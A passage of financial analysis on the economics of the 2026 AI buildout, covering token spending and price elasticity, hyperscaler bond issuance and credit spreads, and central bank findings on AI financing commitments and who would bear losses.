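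But some of Anthropic's customers also rely on investors' money. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in November 2025 in a round that the investment firm Coatue co-led. Three months later, Coatue co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic. Anysphere buys tokens from Anthropic, so some of the money Coatue put into Anysphere may have become Anthropic revenue and supported the price at which Coatue invested in Anthropic. Nvidia, which makes chips that AI companies use, also invested in both companies.

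Cursor has paying customers of its own, so the loop is less closed than it sounds. If a start-up collects $10 million from its users and spends $15 million on tokens, its users' money can cover two thirds of the bill. Only the other third has to come from investors, and the spending that users cover could continue if the investors left.

### Who buys the most tokens

Slok concluded on 22 October, in Apollo's *Circularity in AI Shows Up in Token Spending Too*, that the start-ups buying the most computing power pay for it with venture capital (money from investors in young companies) instead of their own earnings. Venture capital firms back 80% of the top 1% of AI spenders, compared with 13% of companies with typical spending.

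His data come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for more than 85,000 US businesses. Ramp sees what its clients pay, so its figures are more reliable than executives' recollections. Spending is highly concentrated. The top 1% of companies spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July, more than 600 times as much as the typical company, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The typical company therefore spent about $12 per employee that month. Fortune (2026), using Ramp's data, reported that the top 1% supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses.

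If venture-backed companies account for 80% of the top group's spending as well as 80% of its members, they supply about 64% of the labs' business revenue. If a funding shortage made them halve their token budgets, that revenue would fall by about a third.

The true exposure is probably smaller, for several reasons. Ramp's clients are unusually keen on AI. In September, 56% of them paid for it, while the Census Bureau found that only about a quarter of US businesses used it. Ramp's data also exclude consumers' subscriptions, foreign buyers and companies that pay by other means. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, found a 4.7-fold rise in AI spending on Ramp's panel, while Anthropic's sales rose almost three times as much. Much of Anthropic's growth must have come from spending outside Ramp's data or from market share taken from rivals.

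"Venture-backed" also means only that venture investors own shares in a company. Some venture-backed companies are profitable, and others have enough revenue to cover their AI bills. Slok's figures don't distinguish these companies from start-ups that would collapse without new funding.

Amazon offers some evidence of wider demand. Spending by Fortune 500 companies on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, rose nearly sevenfold in a year. Amazon didn't say how much they had spent before, so the increase may be small in dollar terms. But these are the established companies that Slok described as pulling back.

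### The slowdown in token spending

Slok argued in Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* on 20 October that the appetite for computing power "may exist only when compute is effectively free". He again used figures from Ramp, whose clients' AI spending had barely grown in August or September. The top 1% had cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

Spending then rose 1.65% in October to a new peak, and the top 1% also spent more (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). So spending had stalled for a couple of months but had not collapsed. But 1.65% a month compounds to only 22% a year, far below the 55% that even Tunguz's low estimate of required revenue assumes.

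Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, blames the weakness partly on competition. He argues in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) that cheaper models and models that need fewer tokens are pushing spending down. The average price that American businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Phillips (2026) notes in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single token price covers the whole market, but that several public indexes have fallen.

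Agents that work day and night without supervision could raise demand a great deal, but there is little sign of them in the data yet. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) finds that business token use holds steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, just as card spending does. People still seem to start and supervise most of the work. That leaves room for growth, but it also means that data centres serving these customers need enough chips for busy weekdays and may earn much less from them at weekends.

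Four months earlier, in June, Slok had taken the opposite view of cheap tokens. He described rising expenditure as "Jevons paradox in action", after the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. According to Fortune (2026), Slok's evidence was that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, yet an index from the data company Silicon Data showed that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

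Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its May peak* describes that index as a blended dollar rate per million tokens, so it doesn't appear to measure total spending. If that's right, a doubling means the average token cost twice as much, perhaps because customers had moved to better models, and the 20% fall since May doesn't show that customers are spending less. Ramp's dollar figures are better evidence for the October note than Silicon Data's index was for the June one.

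### What happens when the price halves

According to Ma, Slok also wrote in October that demand for computing power is highly sensitive to price. He meant this as a warning, but that sensitivity helps revenue when prices are falling.

Economists measure this sensitivity with the price elasticity of demand. If use is proportional to the price raised to the power of minus two, the elasticity is 2, so halving the price quadruples use and doubles revenue. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles use and leaves revenue unchanged. Below 1, cutting the price reduces revenue.

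Suppose a lab sells 100 units at $1 each, and each unit costs 40 cents to produce. The lab earns $100 in revenue and $60 in profit. The table shows what happens if it halves the price.

| Elasticity | Units sold | Revenue | Profit if a unit still costs 40 cents | Profit if the cost also halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | $71 | $14 | $42 |
| 1 | 200 | $100 | $20 | $60 |
| 1.2 | 230 | $115 | $23 | $69 |
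| 2 | 400 | $200 | $40 | $120 |

Even with an elasticity of 2, profit falls by a third unless the cost per unit falls too. Better chips and more efficient models cut that cost, and competition makes sellers pass much of the saving on to customers. But newer chips that produce tokens more cheaply don't reduce what a data centre owner has already paid for its older ones.

Slok's two claims in the 20 October note are hard to reconcile. If demand were very sensitive to price, the fall of about 40% in the price since March should have raised spending sharply, but spending levelled off in August and September, which suggests an elasticity close to 1.

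Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, suggest the same. Paid token use there rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November while spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four weeks, use rose 39% but spending didn't grow.

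*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, also estimates short-run elasticities just above 1. At an elasticity of 1.2, the price would have to fall by about 97% to double revenue, and the industry would have to supply 64 times as many tokens.

Simple before-and-after comparisons probably overstate how sensitive demand is to price, because better models and new customers would have increased use somewhat even at the old price. But over several years companies can redesign their work around cheap AI, so the long-run response may be larger than these short-term comparisons show.

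A single lab gains much more from a price cut than the industry does. After OpenAI discounted Terra and Luna, their share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, according to *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, a post from OpenRouter. About three quarters of that gain came from competitors' models. Each lab therefore has a good reason to cut prices, even when the labs as a group would earn more by keeping prices where they were.

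Slok's warning is more convincing if sellers need to raise prices to cover their costs. With an elasticity of 2, doubling the price would cut use by three quarters and revenue by half. Even with an elasticity of 1.2, doubling the price would cut revenue by 13% and leave more than half the chips idle.

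## What the bond market charges

Data centre owners are spending years ahead of the revenue they need, so they depend on investors to lend to them in the meantime. Those investors lent more in 2026 than ever before, but by the autumn they wanted noticeably higher interest from most AI borrowers and far higher interest from the weakest.

### Who borrowed how much

Matt Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the investment manager Invesco. On 30 November, Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, gave these figures for the year:

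| Company | Dollar bonds | Foreign-currency bonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63bn | about $36bn | $99bn |
| Alphabet | $45bn | about $35bn | $80bn |
| Meta | $25bn | none listed | $25bn |
| Oracle | $25bn | none listed | $25bn |
| Microsoft | none | none | none |
| All five | $158bn | about $71bn | $229bn |

The last company row was out of date because Microsoft had sold bonds about a month earlier. Goldman Sachs put the five companies' total at $296 billion in early November, after they had raised $67 billion in one week, according to 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). Subtracting that week's bonds leaves $229 billion, the same as Brill's total, so his figures almost certainly stop before 29 October.

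Alphabet then borrowed C$6 billion (about US$4 billion) on 19 November, and Amazon priced a $13 billion bond sale on 1 December. The two deals bring the total for the year to about $313 billion.

Other published totals range from $132 billion to about $500 billion, mostly because they cover different dates and borrowers. The fund manager Vanguard counted $132 billion through July (*By the Numbers*, Chief Investment Officer). It compared this with the supply of US investment-grade bonds, so it probably left out most foreign-currency borrowing. Bloomberg counted nearly $368 billion by late October, but included data-centre developers, according to *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (华尔街见闻, 2026). The Straits Times's figure of about $500 billion covers the wider tech sector over nine months.

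Totals for 2025 borrowing also vary, from Vanguard's $93 billion to the $121 billion in Roytburg (2026), *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*. A claim that borrowing has doubled or tripled should therefore be based on the same count for both years.

Bloomberg also ranked Amazon as the world's fourth-largest bond issuer of 2026, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy and ahead of France and Britain. The ranking must exclude ordinary government auctions, because otherwise the United States would be first. Still, Amazon now borrows enough to strain demand in any single market. In June it sold C$14 billion of bonds, a Canadian record for a corporate bond sale, according to Reuters' *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal* (2026). In September its first sterling sale raised £4 billion and drew more than £12 billion of demand,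 according to Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026).

The year's borrowing has already exceeded Goldman's forecast. Goldman said this was because the five companies together had negative free cash flow in the third quarter and some were raising money early for 2027 in case investors became less willing to lend. It expects the five companies to sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027, and individual data centre projects to borrow about $300 billion more.

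### Eight days of bond sales

Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised $50 billion and €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November, according to company filings cited in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Microsoft raised more than $25 billion of that in its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Goldman had just predicted that Microsoft wouldn't need to borrow that quarter.

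Meta sold $15 billion of dollar bonds in five parts (Reuters, *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale to fund AI expansion*, 2026) and €9 billion of euro bonds in six. Oracle and Alphabet together raised the remaining $16 billion or so. The table lists some of the bonds and their coupons (fixed yearly interest).

| Borrower | Due | Amount | Coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2031 | $3.25bn | 5.85% |
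| Meta | 2033 | $3.25bn | 6.25% |
| Microsoft | 2046 | not given | 6.15% |
| Meta | 2046 | not given | 7.35% |
| Oracle | 2046 | not given | 8.65% |
| Meta | 2031 | €1.75bn | 4.30% |
| Meta | 2044 | €1.75bn | 6.05% |
| Meta | 2065 | €1.50bn | 6.40% |

The three bonds due in 2046 make the fairest comparison because the companies also sold them within days of each other. To borrow $10 billion, Oracle would pay $865 million a year and Microsoft $615 million. General interest rates can't explain the $250 million difference, since both companies faced the same ones.

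Meta had no trouble finding lenders at the rates it offered. Its November dollar sale drew up to $58 billion of orders, or 3.9 times the amount on offer, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). The ratio was almost the same in April, when Meta drew $96 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds. But in November it had to offer 2.2 percentage points more than the US government on its longest bond, a gap nearly 0.9 points wider than in April.

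Orders for the euro bonds reached a record €53 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*). Investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order often ask for more bonds than they want, so order books exaggerate demand.

Meta's euro bonds carry lower coupons than its dollar bonds, but Meta earns much of its money in dollars, and hedging against a rise in the euro would cancel much of the saving. The main attraction of borrowing in euros is probably access to more lenders.

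Of Meta's €9 billion in euro bonds, €5 billion falls due in 2038 or later (Rijo, 2026, *AI's debt bill*). Long bonds protect Meta from having to find new lenders in a bad year, but it will be paying interest on them long after it has scrapped the chips it bought in 2026.

The convertible bonds Amazon sold in December carry a coupon of only 0.75%. Holders can exchange them for shares at about $341 each, 30% above the price on the day of the sale. Investors accept the low coupon because they gain if the shares rise by more than that. Amazon also plans to spend about $1.39 billion on contracts that limit the dilution of existing shareholders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Including this spending, the bonds cost Amazon about 4.2% a year until they mature in January 2030, not counting any shares it has to hand over.

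### Higher rates and wider spreads

Meta's highest dollar coupon was 7.5%, presumably on its longest dollar bonds, which run to 2056. If so, about 5.3 points of that coupon match what the US government paid, and the other 2.2 points are Meta's spread. With April's spread of about 1.3 points, the coupon would have been about 6.6%, so the wider spread costs Meta about $9 million a year on every $1 billion of these bonds.

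Government yields had risen as well. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its benchmark rate on 16 September and held it at 3.75–4% on 28 October. Moltzen wrote on 1 December that the Fed would consider another increase the following week. The Fed sets only a very short-term rate. Ten-year government bond yields also depend on expected inflation and the demand for borrowing. In early October they passed 5.3%, their highest since 2002. The Straits Times cited inflation from the war against Iran and high energy prices as causes, along with AI borrowing.

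For companies in general, borrowing costs have risen almost entirely because government yields have risen. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman, found that the average spread on investment-grade bonds had widened by only one basis point between 15 August and 15 October, according to 鉅亨網's *高盛示警* (2026). The spread widened by 27 and 15 basis points at the start of the Fed's two previous rounds of rate increases. Yet the average investment-grade yield had passed 6%, for only the third time since the financial crisis.

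AI companies paid wider spreads than other investment-grade borrowers. When Papai excluded nine of them (the five hyperscalers and four chip and server makers) from the investment-grade index, the average spread fell by 2 to 2.5 basis points. The nine made up slightly more than 6% of the index, so their average spread must have been roughly 33 to 42 basis points wider than that of the other companies.

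A year earlier, removing the nine companies from the index had widened its average spread by half a basis point. They were then slightly under 4% of the index, which implies that they paid about 13 basis points less than other companies. Within a year, lenders were charging them considerably more than the average borrower. Part of the change may come from longer bonds, which usually have wider spreads, since the nine companies' share of the index's sensitivity to interest rates had grown faster than their share of its value.

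Papai thought the calm in the wider market was temporary. He found no AI bond sale of more than $3 billion in September or the first half of October, though he must have left out Amazon's sterling sale. Once the AI companies returned to the bond market at the end of October, the average investment-grade spread came within four basis points of its March high of 93. Goldman expected it to rise slightly further.

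Brill, by contrast, put the average in the high 70s and wrote that heavy borrowing had not affected the wider market. He may have used a different index, and his spread may have been a month old, as his issuance figures were.

### Concessions and default swaps

When a company sells new bonds, it usually has to offer a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds, or investors would buy the existing ones instead. Traders call the difference a new-issue concession. If a company's ten-year bonds yield 6% in the market and it sells new ones at 6.18%, the concession is 18 basis points.

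Since the start of 2025, AI companies had paid an average of about eight basis points in extra yield to sell large bonds quickly. In early November, their average was more than twice that, according to Goldman's credit strategist Amanda Lynam, while other companies paid less than seven basis points.

Ten extra basis points on the $67 billion that the hyperscalers raised in those eight days would directly cost them only $67 million a year. But investors who can buy a new Meta bond at a higher yield will pay less for an old one, which raises the old bond's yield. Meta then has to add its next concession to that higher yield. If a company borrows several times in a year, small concessions can accumulate into a much wider spread.

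Credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt, measure worry about default more directly. On 22 October the price for Meta reached a record 114.79 basis points a year, Ma reported. At that price, protecting $10 million of Meta's debt for five years would have cost about $115,000 a year. If Meta defaulted and its bonds fell to 40 cents on the dollar, the seller of the swap would pay the buyer $6 million.

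Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost 1,145 basis points a year in October, ten times as much. By 30 November, insuring $10 million of its debt cost about $2.3 million up front plus $500,000 a year, according to the clearing-house prices in Moltzen. Insuring the same amount of Oracle's debt cost about $1 million up front plus $100,000 a year.

These prices are easier to compare as a single yearly rate. The conversion below assumes lenders recover 40% after a default and interest rates are 4%, so the November figures are approximate.

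| Company | October price | 30 November price, converted |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 115bp | no figure |
| Broadcom | 136bp | no figure |
| Nvidia | no figure | about 135bp |
| Oracle | 261bp | about 350bp |
| CoreWeave | 1,145bp | about 1,300bp |

The price of default protection on Oracle's debt was already at a record high in October. In July 2024, buyers of that protection had received $260,000 up front, equivalent to only about 40 basis points a year. Worry about Oracle and CoreWeave therefore kept growing in November, while Brill described the wider market as calm.

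These prices probably overstate the risk of default. If lenders would lose 60% in a default, a price of 115 basis points implies that Meta has about a 1.9% chance of defaulting each year, or one chance in eleven over five years. That seems too high for a company that Moody's rates Aa3, its fourth-highest grade, and expects to keep more cash than debt. Sellers of protection charge extra for bearing the risk, and some buyers push up the price because they want to hedge large holdings of AI bonds or bet against AI in general. Changes in price over time and differences between companies are therefore more informative than the implied probabilities.

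### The interest burden

The hyperscalers have added $365 billion of debt since the end of 2024. At an assumed interest rate of 5.5%, that debt costs about $20 billion a year, while their annual EBITDA has grown by $323 billion, about sixteen times as much. Even at 8.65%, the rate on Oracle's 2046 bonds, the interest would be only $32 billion a year.

Refinancing old bonds would add little to the hyperscalers' interest costs. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have $9.5 billion of bonds due in the first half of 2027, on which they pay about $276 million a year in interest. Replacing those bonds at 6% would add roughly $300 million a year, while the $440 billion that Goldman expects the hyperscalers to borrow in 2027 would add $26 billion a year at the same rate.

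Interest is a small part of what the data centres cost, though. According to Vanguard, the five companies' capital spending was $416 billion in 2025, and analysts expected $777 billion in 2026. If the combined $1.19 trillion were split between chips and buildings as in the earlier $100 billion example, depreciation would be about $167 billion a year, more than eight times the extra interest.

| Annual amount | Five hyperscalers |
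|---|---|
| Growth in EBITDA since the end of 2024 | $323bn |
| Depreciation on 2025 and 2026 spending | –$167bn |
| Interest on the added debt | –$20bn |
| Left before tax | $136bn |

Search advertising, online shopping and ordinary software also grew, so the new data centres produced only part of the growth. If they had produced all of it, the $136 billion plus the $20 billion paid to lenders would be a return of about 13% before tax, above the 9% cost of capital in the earlier example. But the new data centres would be earning less than their depreciation if the older businesses produced half of the $323 billion.

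That verdict would be too harsh, because many of the data centres haven't opened yet and so can't have earned anything. The comparison also leaves out depreciation on those data centres, which starts only once they are in use, and rent on leases that haven't begun. It is good evidence that the hyperscalers can pay their interest, but shareholders can learn very little from it about what AI earns.

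A company also can't use all of its EBITDA to repay debt. Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027. If they borrowed the full $200 billion at 6%, they would owe another $12 billion in interest every year. They would in effect be borrowing both to build and to pay interest, which they can do only while investors are willing to lend.

Goldman forecasts $440 billion of new bonds in 2027, more than twice the cash shortfall Brill estimates. Dividends, maturing debt and early borrowing for 2028 could account for some of the difference, but Goldman may expect more spending or less cash from operations than Brill does.

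Brill expects free cash flow to turn positive again by 2029, helped by EBITDA growth of 30% a year from 2026. At that rate, EBITDA of $100 in 2026 would grow to $220 by 2029. At 15% a year, which is still fast for most companies, it would reach only $152, and the hyperscalers could keep borrowing for much longer than Brill expects.

### Whether higher rates slow the building

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, rejected the idea that investors expect such high returns from AI that borrowing costs no longer matter. "Interest rates get in the cracks," he told reporters on 28 October (Estrada, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors*). He cited wider spreads on some assets as evidence that investors were becoming more selective.

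Eight days earlier, in *The AI boom doesn't answer to the Fed*, Hoffman (2026) had argued nearly the opposite, that AI giants were still borrowing as rates rose and that this weakened the Fed's main tool against inflation.

The arithmetic supports Hoffman's view for the strongest borrowers. In the earlier $100 billion example, an extra percentage point of interest raises the revenue needed by less than 4%. A company that expects customers to fill the building won't cancel it over an increase that small. Microsoft and three others started their $67 billion of borrowing the day after Warsh spoke.

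Even so, according to Goldman, those companies borrowed some of the money early because they feared that they might not be able to later. By mid-November, Meta had also sold $37.5 billion of new shares and prepared to sell up to $60 billion more, and Alphabet had raised $84.75 billion from shareholders, according to Rijo. Selling shares keeps debt down and protects a company's credit rating, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business.

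Warsh's argument is much stronger for weaker companies. By October, some specialist cloud companies were paying more than 9% to borrow, and data centre developers were paying up to 7.2% even on investment-grade bonds. Brill reports that lenders also increasingly want borrowers to repay sooner, offer more collateral and finish a project before seeking money for it. Developers that need the money to finish building can't meet that last condition, even if they offer to pay a higher rate.

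Higher rates may affect who builds the data centres more than how many are built. A neocloud that can't borrow may lose its customers to Microsoft, or rent out its computing power through a hyperscaler that guarantees its debts.

In September, Warsh also partly blamed the hyperscalers' borrowing for higher government yields, saying that "the competition for capital is real". Mark Malek of the investment firm Siebert Financial explained in The Straits Times that someone who would have bought a government bond may buy one of Microsoft's instead, so the government has to offer a higher yield. If the hyperscalers keep borrowing regardless of the rate, the Fed has to restrain everyone else more to slow the economy by the same amount, and home buyers and ordinary manufacturers would cut back before Microsoft did.

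### What bond prices can show

Microsoft could cover its interest payments from its software business even if its data centres earned little. Its low borrowing cost therefore shows that investors trust it to repay them, but not whether they expect AI to be profitable.

High yields are ambiguous too. Investors who already own plenty of Meta's bonds may want a higher yield before they buy more, because buying more concentrates their risk in one company. Concessions of 18 basis points, with orders still several times the size of the sale, look more like a sign of heavy supply than of lost confidence.

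The supply of bonds explains Oracle's borrowing costs much less well. Microsoft sold more bonds than Oracle in the same eight days, yet it paid 2.5 percentage points less. Lenders evidently thought Oracle was less able to repay. Oracle had negative free cash flow of $5.4 billion in its latest quarter and already owed about $125 billion in early October, and its older business is much smaller than Microsoft's.

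CoreWeave has no older business, so the cost of insuring its debt is the closest thing to a market price for the risk of AI data centres themselves. Investors charge 1,300 basis points, which reflects serious doubt that its chips will earn enough to repay the debt. But the price also reflects how much CoreWeave has borrowed and how few customers it relies on. An owner with less debt could profit from the same chips.

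Lenders and shareholders can want opposite things. On 5 November, the S&P 500 fell by 4.4% after candidates who had promised to restrict data centres won elections across the United States. Shareholders had been counting on growth that new limits might prevent. But limits that forced a hyperscaler to build less could make its existing lenders safer, because it would borrow less and keep more of the cash from its older businesses.

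Brill thinks the main credit risk is that companies build more than customers want, even if the hyperscalers can repay their debts. He is keeping some of Invesco's money in reserve because he expects AI bonds to get cheaper as more borrowers compete for investors' money.

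## What central banks and rating agencies found

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England counted what the big technology companies had promised to pay in future, as well as the visible debt that investors price in the bond market. They also asked who would lose money if AI earned less than expected.

### The Fed's count

*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed's Financial Stability Report of 13 November has a section on how companies finance data centres, while the five previous editions had none. By October, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for what the Fed calls advanced computing, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. The hyperscalers' bonds make up about a third of that. Chipmakers, data centre developers and neoclouds also borrow, often through private loans or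 project finance.

This AI debt was about 31% of what non-financial companies with investment-grade ratings borrowed in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank of England puts the figure at 8%, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), but the Bank counts only the hyperscalers' bonds and compares them with investment-grade corporate bonds worldwide.

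The Fed also found more than $3 trillion of commitments at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion of this is rent on leases that have not yet begun. The other $2 trillion or more consists of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said AI financing obligations exceeded $3 trillion and had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He expected that debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, so the obligations would be nearly four times as large.

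### How a promise turns into a debt

A future lease becomes a debt in four steps. Suppose a developer wants to build a $10 billion data centre for a hyperscaler.

1. The hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, starting when the building opens in 2028. It mentions the lease in a note to its accounts but records no debt.
2. The developer takes the lease to lenders. They lend it most of the $10 billion, because a company with excellent credit has promised to pay the rent.
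3. The building opens. The hyperscaler now records a liability of about $9.7 billion, which is what 15 yearly payments of $1 billion are worth today at an interest rate of 6%.
4. The hyperscaler pays $1 billion a year until 2043, whether or not it has customers for the computing power.

The liability appears in 2028 however well AI sells. Customers' payments would cover the rent if sales are strong, but if demand falls short of expectations, the hyperscaler would still owe $1 billion a year on a half-empty building.

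A guarantee costs the guarantor nothing unless the tenant stops paying. Suppose a chipmaker guarantees the rent of an AI lab with weak credit, at $1 billion a year for ten years. After two years, demand for AI falls and the lab stops paying, which leaves the chipmaker responsible for the remaining $8 billion. It can look for another tenant, but if market rents have fallen by 40%, the new tenant will pay only $600 million a year. The chipmaker must then cover the other $400 million a year, or $3.2 billion over eight years, while it is also selling fewer chips.

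Nvidia made a promise of this kind in August, when it guaranteed up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus that SB Energy is developing and OpenAI is due to rent. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explains in *How to Read an AI Headline* that Nvidia pays if the tenant becomes insolvent or misses a payment and fails to make it up. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. Nvidia would also lose sales if OpenAI failed, because OpenAI relies heavily on its chips.

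Other guarantees cover the value of an asset instead of the rent. Suppose a tenant promises that a building will be worth at least $7 billion when the tenant moves out. If the owner can then sell it for only $4 billion, the tenant pays the $3 billion difference. A slump in AI would lower the building's price and give the tenant a reason to leave. Meta has given a guarantee like this on its Louisiana data centre but has recorded no liability, because it judges that it probably won't have to pay. Meta may well be right, but under this approach the liability appears in the accounts only after the outlook has worsened.

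*美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed's findings, reports that chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies use as loan collateral. These guarantees help sell more chips today, but in a glut, chipmakers would owe money on old chips while struggling to sell new ones.

### Why $3 trillion of promises isn't $3 trillion of debt

Cape Fear Advisors, a research and advisory firm, tried to reconstruct the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings for the middle of 2026.

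| Commitment | Amount | Largest item |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14tn | Microsoft, $329bn |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93tn | Alphabet, $707bn |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115bn | Alphabet, $51bn |
| Total | $3.18tn | |

The Fed hasn't explained exactly what it put in each category, but this total is close to the Fed's. Guarantees for other companies are only about 4% of it, or 7% including Nvidia's August guarantee in Ohio. Nearly all the rest is rent and orders for the companies' own use.

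Adding the $3 trillion to the companies' debt would be misleading, as the Fed warned. One reason is that the Fed counted future payments at face value. The lease in the example would add $15 billion to the Fed's total, although the liability is worth $9.7 billion. Recorded debt, by contrast, excludes future interest. A company that sells a $10 billion bond for 15 years at 6% will pay $19 billion in all but records a debt of only $10 billion.

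The total also counts every guarantee as if it will be paid in full, and it probably counts some spending twice. For example, Meta has agreed to buy $10 billion of computing from Google. If Google ordered chips to supply it, the total may include both Meta's contract and Google's order, even though Meta's payments would help pay for the chips.

The buyer in a purchase contract also gets something it can use or sell. Nvidia has committed $279 billion to the supplies and manufacturing capacity it needs to make chips, and that commitment would be a heavy burden only if customers stopped ordering.

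The Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies the estimate covers.

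| Estimate | Companies | Debt | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | about $770bn | $2.8tn |
| Federal Reserve | the same five, Broadcom, Nvidia | about $800bn | over $3tn |
| Bank of England | the same five, SpaceX | just over $4tn including commitments | |

These three totals are similar, but they aren't independent findings because they all rely mainly on the companies' own accounts. The $4 trillion is closer to an upper limit on what the six companies might have to pay than to a forecast of losses.

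These figures exclude the debts of developers and neoclouds, as well as OpenAI's rent in Ohio, because OpenAI isn't one of the companies covered. They overstate what the largest companies owe, but leave out many of the borrowers most likely to default.

### Who would lose the money

When a hyperscaler signs a lease or a guarantee, a weaker company can borrow on the strength of the hyperscaler's credit. The Fed concluded that these arrangements could pass losses on to the largest technology companies in a slump, and that those companies' reported liabilities may greatly understate their potential losses. Lenders bear any losses the guarantees don't cover.

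Those lenders don't share losses equally. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion, of which $7 billion has first claim on the data centre and $3 billion has second claim. If the developer fails and the data centre sells for $6 billion, the lenders with second claim lose all $3 billion, while those with first claim lose $1 billion. According to the Fed, the riskier portions belong mainly to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses) and other private lenders.

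Some of these lenders were already under pressure. According to 樊's summary of the Fed report, the prices of business development companies had fallen, funds were still limiting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more money than they put in. A fund in that position can't easily lend more to a developer that runs short of cash during construction.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to this financing. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) lists the borrowers as large technology companies, data centre developers, special-purpose companies set up for AI projects, private credit funds and utilities. Many of them would survive a slump in AI because they have other sources of revenue, such as Microsoft's software business or a utility's other customers.

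If borrowers behind a tenth of that $1 trillion defaulted and the banks recovered 40% of the debt, the banks would lose $60 billion, roughly what JPMorgan Chase, the biggest of them, earns in a year. Several banks would share the loss, and the Fed found that banks' capital was near a historic high. The loss would hurt but probably wouldn't cause a large bank to fail.

The main weakness in this calculation is the assumption that only a tenth would default. A bank may lend to a developer, to the private credit fund that also lends to the developer, and to the utility that builds a power plant for the site. The bank records three different borrowers, but all three depend on the same tenant.

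Barr worries that investors would panic because "it is hard to know where risk resides". An investor who can't tell which insurer holds the bad loans may sell the bonds of every insurer, which can spread losses to companies that had little to do with AI.

Companies in the Nasdaq share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November before prices partly recovered. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that vulnerabilities it had already identified made some market moves larger, but that little of the trouble spread between markets. This is mildly reassuring, but the fall was only a partial test. A fall in share prices doesn't trigger a rent guarantee, so nobody has yet seen how those guarantees would work in a crisis.

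### What the Fed's contacts fear

Twice a year, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people at banks, investment funds and advisory firms what might threaten the financial system. In September and October 2026, 87% named AI, up from 50% in May. The share was 30% in autumn 2025, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025).

Only 23 people answered the latest survey, so 87% means 20 people. Their answer was still by far the most common. The second most common, named by 52%, was a broad fall in the price of shares and other risky assets.

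Not all of the 20 were worried about debt. 樊 reports that they also mentioned high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks. Someone who expects AI to become very good at breaking into banks could name AI as a risk and still think data centres will make a lot of money. The survey therefore only weakly supports Slok's argument that customers gain too little from AI to keep paying for it.

The answers also predate Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive of Nvidia, one of the main guarantors. He resigned on 12 November, two weeks after the Fed's data end.

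### The telecom boom

The Fed also found that the pace of data centre investment may soon exceed that of the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic. Traffic grew quickly, but the companies laid far more cable than anyone needed at the time, and the price of capacity collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the best-known builders, went bankrupt in 2002.

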